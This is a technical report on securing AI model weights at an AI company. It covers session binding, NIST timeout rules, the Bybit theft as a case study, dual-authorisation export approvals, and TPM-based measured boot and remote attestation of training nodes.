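DBSC assumes that the device was clean when the session began. Malware already in the browser can bind the session to an unprotected key or to the attacker's own TPM. The website cannot detect this from the protocol, because DBSC deliberately sends no information that would identify the device. For the same reason, a company cannot use DBSC to confirm that a session belongs to one of its enrolled laptops.

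Single sign-on also lets malware use an employee's existing login to start a session in another application without a password, using a key that the malware created and can export. The W3C draft addresses this by making each application accept only the key that already protects the central session. Ackerman and colleagues were still developing this feature in April 2026, along with a way to bind sessions to keys the company already trusts. Until a company has such a feature, the applications employees reach through a bound login may be less well protected than the login itself.

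#### Keys kept in software

A "device-bound" credential can use a key stored in software rather than in a chip. DPoP lets the program choose its own key and requires no special hardware. The W3C draft leaves the choice of protection to the browser, and Google is considering software keys for devices without secure hardware.

A private key stored in software still protects a token that leaks through a log or a compromised server, because neither contains the key. It offers much less protection if the host that holds the key is compromised, because malware may be able to copy both the key and the token. The company's access inventory should therefore record where each private key is stored as well as which protocol uses it.

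#### Long training jobs

A training run can last for months, and a job may wait in a queue for days before it starts. If its credential expires in the meantime, the job may fail to read data or save a checkpoint. A 90-day token in the job's settings is an easy solution, but every node can read it. An attacker who copies the token from one node at a random point in its lifetime can use it for 45 days on average, possibly long after the job has finished.

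It is safer to issue the credential when the job starts and renew it while the job runs. With SPIRE's default one-hour certificates, a single copied certificate and its key would work for half an hour on average. The training software has to load each new certificate without restarting, which engineers should test before a long run. Renewal should stop when the job ends, or the access will outlast the job.

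The job also needs less access than engineers often give it. A program that saves checkpoints may only need to write new files and read the latest one to resume after a failure. If its credential allows nothing else, an attacker on a node cannot use it to collect every earlier checkpoint.

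## Re-authentication, continuous checks and approval of single actions

A training job can renew its credential with nobody present. For staff, companies usually add re-authentication, where a person must prove their identity again during a session or before the next one. This confirms that someone who can pass the login is responding at that moment, but it does not check what else is running on the device. A researcher whose laptop contains malware will still enter the right password and touch the right security key, and the malware can then use the renewed session as it used the old one.

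Official US guidance gives re-authentication a similarly narrow purpose. NIST's *Session Management* requires periodic re-authentication "to confirm the subscriber's continued presence", for example to check that the user has not walked away without logging out.

### Session limits by assurance level

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-63B-4, 2025) define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). AAL1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors. AAL3 also requires two, one of which must be a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware.

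NIST sets limits on two session timeouts. The overall timeout ends a session a fixed time after the last login, even if the user is still active. The inactivity timeout ends it after a set period without user activity.

| Level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | "SHOULD be no more than 30 days" | "MAY be applied but is not required" |
| AAL2 | "SHOULD be no more than 24 hours" | "SHOULD be no more than 1 hour" |
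| AAL3 | "SHALL be no more than 12 hours" | "SHOULD be no more than 15 minutes" |

"SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation, so the 12-hour limit at AAL3 is the only figure in the table that an organisation must meet to conform. At the lower levels it must set an overall limit, but that limit may be longer than the recommended one. After an inactivity timeout at AAL2, the service may let the user back in with just a password or a fingerprint, while at AAL3 the user has to repeat the full login.

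According to NIST's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, an earlier edition required users at AAL2 to log in again at least every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity. The 2025 edition allows fewer prompts at that level and lets organisations extend the limits further if they use device-bound sessions.

Malware can defeat the inactivity timeout by sending a request every few minutes, because any activity resets the timer. The overall timeout is harder to get around, since only a new login resets it, but a company can easily weaken it by accident. A login service and the applications behind it keep separate sessions, and when an application's session expires, the login service may start a new one without asking the user for anything. A checkpoint store with a 12-hour limit therefore has to check when the person last logged in, which may be much earlier than when the latest session started.

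### The theft from Bybit

Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to approve transfers, required a new two-factor login every 12 hours for its cloud systems. That is the longest interval NIST permits at AAL3. Attackers still had access to those systems for more than two weeks in February 2025, and used it to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit. The FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea.

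Safe investigated the attack with the security consultancy Mandiant and described its findings as preliminary. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's statement that the attackers had removed their malware and cleared the laptop's command history. Bybit hired another firm, Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe's cloud systems. Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, according to Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution* (2025).

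On 4 February, the attackers compromised the Mac of a Safe developer who had downloaded what looked like a stock-trading project. The developer was one of the few employees with extensive access to Safe's Amazon cloud account. Amazon issued temporary session tokens after each two-factor login, and the attackers took active ones from the Mac. According to Netlas, they first used the tokens on 5 February at 08:36 UTC, less than 24 hours after infecting the machine.

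At 14:06 the same day, the attackers tried and failed to register their own device for two-factor login on the developer's account. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* describes several failed attempts to create an account instead, but CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* and Netlas both say it was a device. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* attributes the failure to an Amazon rule that temporary tokens cannot change login settings unless they carry proof of a two-factor login. This explanation is an inference, because Elastic did not know how the developer had obtained the tokens.

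The attackers then spent about 12 days exploring Safe's cloud account, keeping to the developer's working hours. On 19 February they altered a file on Safe's website to mislead Bybit's staff. (heise online dates the change to 17 February, but archived copies from the 19th include both versions of the file.) Bybit's staff approved the fraudulent transaction on 21 February. Less than two minutes later someone, probably the attackers, restored the original file, so they could still change Safe's website 16 days after first entering its cloud account.

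The 12-hour rule limited how long each stolen token worked, which probably explains why the attackers worked when the developer did. It could not keep them out, because the real developer kept passing the check. A one-hour limit might have changed little, since malware on the Mac could have collected each new token. Investigators also found that by 17 February, Safe's cloud systems were exchanging traffic with a server the attackers controlled. The attackers may by then have had access that did not depend on the developer's logins.

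The failed registration probably hindered them more. With their own two-factor device, they could have completed a login at any hour, even after Safe had cleaned the Mac. An AI company should likewise require users to log in again with a key they already have before adding a login device.

### How often to ask

Short sessions give a passer-by less time to use a laptop that someone has left unlocked. Pennarun (2025), in *Frequent reauth doesn't make you more secure*, argued that this is the wrong problem to solve, because most attackers are remote and an automatic screen lock protects every open session on an unattended laptop without extra logins. Pennarun wrote for Tailscale, which sells software for connecting to private networks.

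Frequent prompts can also make an attack easier. An attacker who has a user's password can send repeated approval requests to the user's phone until the user accepts one, a method known as multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue. Someone who approves many genuine requests is less likely to notice a false one. A researcher who had to log in every 15 minutes would see 32 prompts in an eight-hour day and about 7,000 in a working year. Each login also gives an attacker another chance to collect her password through a fake login page.

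NIST partly shares this concern. It prefers sessions to making users prove their identity constantly, because poor usability "often creates incentives for workarounds", such as software that stores a PIN so the user doesn't have to enter it.

Pennarun was most critical of sessions that last 7 or 30 days, which he considered too long to stop a thief but short enough to annoy everyone. He thought administrators demand frequent logins mainly because they doubt that changes, such as removing a departing employee's access, will otherwise take effect quickly. Some systems do update a user's permissions only at login. He recommended fixing that delay with continuous background checks, which can cut off a device within minutes if someone reports it lost or it fails a security check.

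He cited no measurements of how often either approach stops an attack, and Tailscale sells checks of the kind he recommends. The company still uses timed logins as well. According to Tailscale's *Key Expiry*, a device's key lasts six months by default and administrators can choose any period from 1 to 180 days, although expiry is off by default for devices that administrators have tagged.

Some of his reasoning also applies less well to an AI company. A developer that aims for SL3 has to consider dishonest employees, who may well be in the office when a colleague steps away. Checks that run in the background often rely on reports from the laptop itself, and malware may be able to falsify them.

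There is less disagreement about high-value actions than the title of Pennarun's article suggests. He accepted 15-minute sessions for bank accounts, and he wanted a check that the user is present immediately before a sensitive action. Such a check avoids most of the fatigue of repeated prompts because sensitive actions are rare. A researcher who exports model weights four times a year would see four of these prompts, and an unexpected fifth would stand out. For everyday work, a company can reasonably use day-long sessions with strict screen locks if it can end a session quickly.

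### Ending a session when something changes

Continuous evaluation applies the zero-trust idea of cutting a session when the evidence behind it changes. NIST describes one form of this, called session monitoring, and recommends that a service respond to signs of fraud by asking for a new login, ending the session or alerting support staff. This is difficult because the system that detects the change is often not the one that holds the session. For example, a device-management server may detect that a laptop has stopped running its security software, while the session to cut is on the checkpoint store.

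The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines messages for passing on such news. They cover events including these:

- an administrator or a login service has revoked a session;
- someone has added, changed or removed a password, security key or other credential;
- a device has stopped meeting the company's security rules;
- the strength of the user's login has changed;
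- information in the user's token, such as a job role, is out of date.

If a researcher's laptop stops running its security software, the message travels as follows.

1. The device-management server records that the laptop no longer meets the rules.
2. It creates a message that names the laptop, the old and new status and the time, and signs it.
3. It sends the message to every service that has subscribed to such events. A service can also collect its messages at intervals, but this adds a delay.
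4. The checkpoint store verifies the signature and finds the sessions that belong to the laptop.
5. The store applies its own policy. It might end the sessions at once, whereas a lunch-menu application might ignore the message.

CAEP standardises the messages but leaves the response to the receiving application, so a company has to test how each application responds. It also has to guard the servers that send the messages, because an attacker who controls one could suppress the warning about a compromised laptop, or report every laptop as compromised and lock out the whole staff.

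Microsoft runs a comparable mechanism in Entra, its login service for organisations. The events that trigger it include deleting or disabling an account, changing a password, and detecting a high risk that someone has taken over the account. Microsoft describes the response as nearly immediate but warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to propagate. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day to take effect. Because an event can end access early, Microsoft gives programs that support the mechanism tokens that last up to 28 hours, compared with about one hour for other programs. If the event never arrives, a stolen long-lived token may work for much longer than a stolen one-hour token.

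A 15-minute delay is much better than letting a session run for another week, but it's still too long to stop a quick theft, since copying a 140-gigabyte model can take less than two minutes.

Continuous evaluation also depends on a person or system noticing that the evidence has changed. Nobody at Safe knew that the developer's Mac was compromised, so no device-management server would have sent a warning. But the cloud logs recorded that the attackers' requests came from a commercial VPN and carried a label indicating Kali Linux, a system designed for security testing, although the compromised machine was a Mac. If Safe had ended any session whose network and operating system no longer matched the login, it might have stopped the first intrusion on 5 February. The attackers could easily have changed the label, but to hide the network they would have had to send their requests through the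 Mac.

### A touch for each action

Many hardware security keys work only when someone touches them. At AAL3, NIST requires "authentication intent" at every login, meaning that the user must respond deliberately to the request. Under RAND's rule for SL2, users must present the key again if more than about a minute has passed since their last login, so the touch serves as a check on individual actions.

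A remote attacker therefore cannot use the key while the researcher is asleep. But most security keys have no screen to show what a touch will approve. Malware can wait until she expects to touch the key, perhaps to open her email, and then send it a request for the checkpoint store instead. She touches it, sees an error message, and touches it again to reach her email. The touch proves that a person was present and willing to approve something, but not which request she meant to approve.

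### Access for one task

Just-in-time access removes the standing permission. A researcher cannot read a checkpoint until she requests access for a particular task. The system then grants access for a limited time and withdraws it automatically.

Suppose 40 researchers each need a checkpoint for two hours a month. With standing permissions, each account has access for all of the month's roughly 730 hours, so an attacker has about 29,200 account-hours of access to exploit. With just-in-time access there are 80, or 1/365 as many. An attacker who compromises one laptop and searches it on an ordinary day will probably find no access to the weights.

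The reduction is smaller against an attacker who can wait. Safe's attackers fitted their work around a developer's schedule for two weeks, and a similar group could wait for the two hours when a researcher has access. Malware on her laptop could also submit a request in her name. If the system grants every request automatically, the request leaves a log entry but barely delays the attacker.

A second person can stop a false request only by finding out whether the researcher made it. An engineer repairing a failing training run at night may need an emergency route that skips this approval, and attackers will look for it. Using the route should alert the security team immediately and grant only the permissions needed for the repair. Restarting a node, for example, does not require permission to copy its weights.

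### Dual authorisation

Dual authorisation (control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue) requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can run. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation also makes it harder for an outside attacker to know whose computers to compromise.

For operations on weights, the draft SL5 standard also requires one of the two people to be a custodian with the highest of its five levels of staff clearance. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by the limits of private vetting. They also want technology to enforce it, and name two ways to do so.

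In a multi-party workflow, software holds the request until it has both approvals. This is flexible, but anyone who can administer the software's host may be able to skip the check. The alternative is split knowledge, in which neither person holds enough information to act alone. Suppose *K* is the key that decrypts a checkpoint, written as a string of bits. The company chooses a random string *A* of the same length and computes

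*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. One custodian receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and the company destroys its copy of *K*. Each string on its own is random and reveals nothing about the key. Together they restore it, because *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*.

An administrator can't bypass this by changing a setting. But some machine has to combine the two strings, and at that moment it holds the whole key. If an attacker controls that machine, the custodians' first joint approval gives the attacker permanent access to everything *K* protects. The company should therefore use a separate key for each checkpoint and combine the strings only on isolated hardware.

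A two-person rule also has to cover every way of getting the same result. Safe routinely had several people check changes to its product, according to heise online, but the attackers still changed the live website. Safe's head of product said only that the attackers had got around its many precautions. Elastic could not tell whether they had rebuilt the application or overwritten one file in the cloud storage that served it. If they overwrote the file, the change would have bypassed source code review.

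Getting two approvals takes time, and NIST tells organisations to consider this delay where safety depends on an immediate response. An AI company can handle most of these cases by requiring two people to approve a release of weights but only one to block a release or shut off access.

### One request to export a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to move a 140-gigabyte checkpoint to another site for a team there to study. Under the draft SL5 standard, both sites would have a weight enclave with a physical limit on outgoing data, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage media. Staff could not type their own copying commands inside the enclave, because it would run only software that the company has tested and signed. The request might proceed as follows.

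1. At 10:00 the researcher fills in a form on her laptop, giving the checkpoint, the destination and the reason. She has no permission to copy weights, and the request does not give her any.
2. An approval service on separate servers looks up the checkpoint in the company's register and retrieves the file's digest. It checks that the destination is on a fixed list, then gives the request a unique number and a deadline of 14:00.
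3. The service sends the request to a custodian and a second approver. Each has a small device used only for approvals, which displays the checkpoint's name and size, the storage drive, the receiving site, the deadline and the fact that the request is for one copy.
4. The custodian calls the researcher on a number already on file and asks her to name the checkpoint and the destination. If her answers match the display, both approvers sign with a touch. Their signatures cover the file's digest, the drive, the site, the number and the deadline.
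5. The export program inside the enclave verifies both signatures. It also computes the digest of the file it is about to copy and stops if this differs from the approved one.
6. The program encrypts the checkpoint so that only the receiving site can read it, writes it to the drive and marks the request number as used. Two authorised people, the minimum the draft allows in the protected area, remove the drive.
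7. The approval expires when the copy is complete, or at 14:00 if nobody has made it. Another copy needs a new request. The service stores a record where neither the researcher nor the approvers can alter it, and the receiving site adds the copy to the inventory.

An attacker on the researcher's laptop could submit a false request, but the researcher would deny making it when the custodian called. The attacker could also change the destination in a genuine request, but the approvers would then see a site that the researcher had not named. Waiting for approval would not help, because the laptop never receives the checkpoint or permission to read it.

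Expiry prevents a second copy from leaving under the same approval, but the first remains at the receiving site until someone deletes it. So before they sign, the approvers need to consider how well that site protects its weights.

### What the approvers see

Bybit's transfers needed approval from at least three people, but they all relied on the same website, run by Safe. An altered file on that website did not affect Safe's other customers, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. When a Bybit signer prepared to approve a transfer, the code replaced the transaction just before signing, then restored the original details. The signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer, but they were giving the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said that all the signers had seen the same thing,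 according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. A fourth signer using that website would probably have approved the transaction too.

The signers had a second source of information in their hardware wallets, small devices that held their signing keys and could display what they were about to sign. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on those devices.

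Checking might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such a device could have displayed and found that the genuine and altered transactions looked much alike, since both were mostly long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was a single value that had changed from 0 to 1, which meant the wallet would run another program's code with the wallet's own authority instead of just sending money as it normally would. Even that was not a clear warning, because Bybit had intentionally approved a transaction of this type the month before.

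A separate device therefore helps only if the approver can understand what it displays. A custodian can compare "Checkpoint 48,000 of Model X to Site B" with what the researcher said on the phone, but few people would notice a wrong character in a 64-character digest. Rivas and colleagues also thought that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet, without the option to run arbitrary code, and that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft. The export program described above is restricted for the same reason. It can only copy one registered file to one listed site, so an attacker has no general-purpose command to hide in a request.

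The misleading display can also come from the approver's own computer. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) groups the Bybit theft with two from 2024, at the exchange WazirX ($230 million) and the lending service Radiant Capital ($50 million), in which attackers also targeted the computers used to manage the systems. Radiant reported that its signers' devices had displayed legitimate transactions while malicious ones went through in the background. Approvers at an AI company should therefore not use their everyday laptops, where they open email and install software, to decide whether weights may leave.

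Two approvers with separate devices can still both be deceived if the devices display text written by the approval service. An attacker who controls that service could send both devices the name of a harmless test model with the digest of the flagship model. Each device should instead hold a signed copy of the checkpoint register and use it to look up the name for the digest it is about to sign. The approvers still depend on the export program to copy only what they signed for, and their signatures cannot show whether an attacker has altered the machine that runs it.

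## Attesting the state of a host

To find out whether an attacker has altered the machine that runs an export program, the company needs a report on the machine's software that an attacker with administrator rights cannot forge. A TPM, the chip that can also prove a device's identity at enrolment, can provide the basis for this report. As the machine starts, each piece of software records in the chip a digest of the next piece, a procedure called measured boot. In remote attestation, the chip signs the record, and another machine uses it to determine whether the host can be trusted.

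### Measured boot

In *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) divides the startup of a modern computer into six phases. Firmware, the software built into the machine, carries out the first four.

1. The first code to run sets up the basic hardware.
2. The firmware prepares its rules about which programs may start.
3. Drivers start the storage, graphics and network devices.
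4. The boot manager chooses a disk partition to start from.
5. The bootloader on that partition runs and loads the kernel.
6. The kernel, the core of the operating system, takes over.

In measured boot, the code in control computes a digest of the next component, sends it to the TPM and only then runs the component. The TPM keeps these measurements in 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which the TPM does by computing

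new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is a hash function, which produces a short digest of its input, and || joins two strings end to end. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used open-source firmware, registers 0 to 7 describe the firmware and 8 to 15 the operating system. Among the first eight, even-numbered registers mostly record code and odd-numbered ones its configuration.

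Suppose, for simplicity, that one register records the whole startup. It begins at R₀, a string of zeros. The digests of the firmware, bootloader and kernel are m₁, m₂ and m₃.

1. The first code measures the firmware: R₁ = H(R₀ || m₁).
2. The firmware measures the bootloader: R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂).
3. The bootloader measures the kernel: R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃).

The company knows the value of R₃ for its approved software. If an attacker has replaced the bootloader, the firmware computes a different digest, m₂′, and the register becomes R₂′ = H(R₁ || m₂′). The final value is then H(R₂′ || m₃), which differs from R₃ even though the kernel is genuine.

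Once the malicious bootloader is running, it can send the TPM any measurement, including m₂, but this only extends the register again. To reach R₃, it would need a value *x* for which H(R₂′ || *x*) = R₃, and finding one would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses with a 256-bit hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again.

The chain has to begin with code that an attacker cannot change. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) that a TPM relies on another component to measure software. Malicious firmware could therefore run a malicious bootloader and still report m₂. The firmware's own digest would expose the malicious firmware, but only if the code that measured it had not been compromised too. Manufacturers often put the first code in the chain in read-only memory.

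A digest of the kernel is also incomplete evidence, because options on the kernel's command line can switch off some of its protections. The boot software from systemd, a set of core Linux programs, measures its own configuration file and any command line a user specified. GRUB, another common bootloader, can use registers 8 and 9 to record command lines and the files it reads. openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* tells users to install a separate version of GRUB for this, so a company should check that its nodes fill those registers.

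### Secure boot

Secure Boot uses signatures to prevent unapproved code from running. Before starting a program, the firmware compares the program's signature or digest with a list of banned entries and a list of permitted ones. The firmware blocks any program that is banned or on neither list. Measured boot records what runs but doesn't block it, so a malicious bootloader still runs.

Secure Boot acts only on the machine itself and, according to the NSA, cannot prove its state to an outsider. The TPM can help because its register 7 records Secure Boot's keys and lists. But a machine can produce valid TPM reports with Secure Boot turned off, and the NSA warns administrators not to assume that one implies the other.

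A training node needs both Secure Boot and measured boot. The usual Secure Boot lists allow many mainstream operating systems, so an attacker might start a properly signed system that the company never chose, or an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot would reveal the substitution, but only after another machine has read the measurement, so the node also needs Secure Boot to stop much malicious code before it can do any damage.

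Attackers have also found ways around Secure Boot. BootHole was a flaw in signed versions of GRUB that let a malformed configuration file run arbitrary code. BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, left machines reporting that Secure Boot was active and enforcing when it no longer was. Banning the flawed bootloaders was difficult because many devices lacked the memory for all the new blocklist entries. A company can avoid this limit by comparing the bootloader's measured digest with that of its current approved version. This comparison is also more likely to catch an old bootloader than checking the Secure Boot status the operating system reports.

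### How remote attestation works

RFC 9334 defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide what the attester may do. In an AI company, these could be a training node, an attestation server and the storage system that holds checkpoints.

1. The node requests a checkpoint. The storage system does not trust the node by default, so it asks for a recent attestation result.
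2. The node contacts the verifier, which sends it a nonce, a random number for one use.
3. The node's TPM signs the nonce together with the current register values. This signed statement is called a quote, and the TPM signs it with the attestation key that the company recorded at enrolment.
4. The node sends the quote and its event log, which lists each measurement and what it refers to.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the key belongs to this node.
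6. The verifier replays the log by applying the register formula to each entry in order. If the results differ from the signed values, the log is incomplete or someone has altered it.
7. The verifier compares the entries with its reference values, which describe the software the company has approved, and signs a result.
8. The node presents the result to the storage system, which applies its own rules. If they allow access, it issues a credential for that checkpoint, perhaps for 15 minutes.

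The verifier needs the log because the final register values are hard to interpret. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) gives the example of register 7, which combines Secure Boot's status with other settings. If its value changes, the verifier cannot tell which setting caused the change. Some measurements also differ from one boot to the next, or between identically configured machines. With the log, the verifier can check that Secure Boot is on and ignore harmless differences. The log is an ordinary file, so the verifier should check it against the registers before trusting it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* points out.

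Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the passport model, because the node carries the verifier's result to the storage system. In their background-check model, the node gives its evidence to the storage system, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport can serve several systems without repeated checks, but it becomes less reliable with age. For access to weights, a background check for each request is safer if the verifier can handle the load.

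The nonce prevents an attacker from saving a clean report and sending it again after infecting the machine, an attack described in the literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021). However, the nonce only shows that the signature is new, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the signed values may be much older. If a node started 60 days ago, its boot measurements describe what it loaded then, even in a quote signed a second ago.

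### Google's production machines

Google uses measured boot to control which machines can work in its data centres. According to a Google account last updated in May 2024, each machine authenticates to the others with a machine credential, a key pair certified by the company's internal certificate authority. The private key is stored encrypted on the machine's disk. Titan, a security chip that Google designed, allows the key to be decrypted only if the machine has started the intended software. Google calls this sealing the credential.

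1. Before a software update, Google's automation tells the credential service which versions the machine should run.
2. The service asks the Titan chip for an encryption key tied to those versions.
3. The service checks that the chip has tied the key to the right versions, then issues a new credential and encrypts it with the key.
4. At the next startup, Titan measures the boot firmware, and each layer measures the one above it. If the measurements match, the operating system receives the credential.

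A machine can use its credential only if it has passed the check, so other machines don't need to examine a quote. A machine that started different software can't decrypt its credential, so it can't authenticate to the rest of the fleet and receives no jobs until an automated system repairs it.

Google also uses sealing to enforce updates. When researchers find a flaw in a kernel, Google releases a corrected version, issues new credentials that only the corrected version can unlock, and revokes the old ones. A machine that misses the update soon drops out of its cluster. Google enforces updates to Titan's own firmware in a similar way. Version 5 of the firmware, for example, can obtain keys for versions 1 to 5 but not for version 6, so a chip with outdated firmware cannot unlock a credential sealed to the newer version.

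Newer machines may contain several processors, such as a network card that runs its own firmware. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a job scheduler that challenges the separate measuring chips in such a machine just before assigning work. The scheduler compares the answers with a signed policy for that machine, which lists the identity of each chip, its firmware and the expected measurements. A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials for the job. The draft SL5 standard similarly requires accelerators to sign their own boot measurements.

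If a machine fails attestation, the repair system tries to reinstall its software. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in its own software updates, so it automatically halts an update and alerts its engineers when failures start to rise. Google does not report failure rates or how many attacks it has detected. Its account is good evidence that a company can attest a very large fleet, but it does not show how often attestation has stopped an intruder.

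Sealing also checks the machine only at startup. After that, the operating system has the credential, and malware that arrives later may be able to use it. Google's threat model also includes an attacker who physically taps the connection between the processor and the security chip to obtain the decrypted credential. The company was still developing a defence against this when it published the account.

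### Approved software can be flawed

A valid quote shows that a machine loaded particular software. If that software has an undiscovered flaw, every node running it will pass attestation while remaining open to attack. Before researchers discovered BootHole, a verifier would have had no reason to reject the affected versions of GRUB.

Malicious code can also get onto the approved list. If an attacker corrupts the company's build system, the company will compute a digest of the corrupted program and add it to the reference values. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* therefore recommends a separate check of provenance, which is evidence of where and how someone built a component. This check can also miss malicious code, since the malicious TanStack packages reportedly carried valid build provenance.

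Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that measurements from a virtual TPM also depend on the integrity of the underlying host. On a rented server, someone who controls that host may therefore be able to falsify the measurements.

### The gap between check and use

A host can pass attestation at 10:00 and be compromised at 10:01. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) examines it for small devices such as sensors. Malware on an electricity sensor could falsify readings for a month and restore the original program just before the monthly check. Checking at random times would not help, because the malware can watch the network connection for an attestation request and erase itself when one arrives. A nonce would not help either, because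 the malware would be gone by the time the device responded.

The proposed solution, RATA, adds a small hardware component that monitors the device's program memory. When that memory changes, the component saves the time in a protected area, and the device includes the latest saved time in its signed report. The verifier compares this with the time of the last authorised update, so malware that has erased itself still leaves evidence of a change. A second version, for devices without a reliable clock, uses the verifier's challenges instead of clock times to date changes. Both versions need little extra hardware and usually make checks faster, because the device does not have to recompute the digest of its whole memory if nothing has changed.

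The method would not transfer directly to a training node. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built it for devices that have about 64 kilobytes of memory and can run code only from a fixed region. A server loads new programs all day, so the time of the latest change would reveal little.

On a server that relies on measured boot alone, the malware doesn't need to erase itself. If an attacker breaks into a running service three days after startup, the registers that record the boot do not change, and the node can keep producing valid quotes until its next restart.

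#### Runtime measurement

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record after startup. Before a program runs or reads a file, the kernel computes the file's digest, adds it to a log and extends a TPM register with it. Administrators choose which files this covers. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, collects quotes and logs from each machine at intervals and compares them with a list of approved files.

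IMA gives servers some of the protection that RATA gives small devices. If an attacker runs a malicious program from disk and then deletes it, the program's digest stays in the log, and removing the entry would leave the log inconsistent with the register. A restart clears both, so the verifier should keep its own copy of earlier logs and investigate any unplanned restart.

However, IMA can miss an intruder for several reasons:

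- It measures files, so it may not record code that an attacker injects directly into the memory of a running program.
- Much training code is written in Python. A policy that covers only programs may record the Python interpreter but not the script it reads.
- An attacker who controls the kernel can stop it from recording anything further. The log may still contain whatever gave the attacker that control.
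- Administrators leave some files out. The example policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* excludes a few file systems that the kernel generates itself. An administrator who also excludes a temporary directory, because its contents keep changing, gives an attacker a place to run programs without a record.

A smaller version of the gap also remains, because a file can change after IMA measures it but before a program uses it. IMA can flag such cases, but Keylime has a setting that makes the verifier ignore them. Turning it on may reduce false alarms, but it would also hide a real attack of this kind.

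#### Periodic re-attestation

Repeated attestation limits how long a detectable intruder keeps access. Suppose a node's credential lasts 15 minutes and the company renews it only after a clean report. If malware that IMA can record arrives at 10:01, the next report will fail, and the last credential will expire by 10:16. Microsoft also recommends treating the release of model weights as a lease that the verifier renews on fresh evidence.

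Fifteen minutes is still long enough to copy a large model over a fast connection, and an expired credential doesn't remove weights already loaded into the node's memory. Re-attestation is therefore better at ending a long intrusion than at preventing a quick theft, and it has no effect on malware that doesn't show up in the measurements. Restarting nodes between jobs removes such malware if it exists only in memory.

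### Relayed quotes and outdated reference values

An attacker may have a compromised node forward the verifier's nonce to a healthy node and return the healthy node's quote as its own. Thequote's signature, nonce and measurements are all genuine, so Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between the evidence and the machine it describes.

In the simplest relay attack, a compromised node forwards a healthy node's quote as its own. The verifier can detect this by checking which attestation key signed the quote, because it expects the compromised node's key. But the attacker could claim to be the healthy node from the start. To prevent this, the node being attested can create a key pair inside its TPM for the session and have the TPM sign a digest of the nonce and the new public key. The verifier then ties the credential to that key. The attacker can still forward the healthy node's quote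 but can't use the credential, because the private key is in the healthy node's TPM. This assumes that the healthy node's software puts only its own key in its quotes, an assumption that attesting the software supports.

If the list of reference values still includes a kernel with a known flaw, an attacker can install that kernel and pass attestation. If the list does not yet include a new kernel, healthy nodes running it will fail. The company should add each new version to the list before installing it anywhere, and remove the old one as soon as the last node has changed over.

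Google stores each machine's signed policy on the machine itself so that the scheduler does not depend on a central database. An attacker on the machine could restore an old policy that permits flawed software. To guard against this, Google gives each policy a serial number that it can revoke, and regularly sends the list of revoked numbers to the machines that act as verifiers. A verifier that has missed the latest list might still accept a revoked policy, so the age of each verifier's list is worth monitoring.

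### What to do when a training node fails

A company has to decide in advance what happens when a node does not pass attestation in the middle of a job. A system fails open if it keeps granting access after a check fails or produces no answer. Engineers may prefer this because it keeps the job running. The responses suggested in the table are stricter. A "failed quote" means a bad signature, a wrong nonce or a log that does not match the registers.

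| Result | Action | Cost of a false alarm | Why failing open defeats the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed quote | Try once more with a new nonce. If that fails, stop renewing credentials and isolate the node. | The job restarts from its last checkpoint on a spare node. | A forged or relayed report would earn the same access as a genuine one. |
| Outdated firmware | Give the node no new jobs and replace it after the next checkpoint. Isolate it at once if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. | A short pause for one node. An error in the reference list could affect every node. | An attacker could reinstall flawed firmware and keep the node's access. |
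| Unknown kernel module | Stop renewing credentials and isolate the node immediately. | The same as for a failed quote. | The module runs with the kernel's rights, so it may read weights in memory and falsify later logs. |
| Missing report | Retry for a few minutes, then let the credential expire. | None if the node answers in time; otherwise a restart. | An attacker could avoid detection by switching off the reporting program. |

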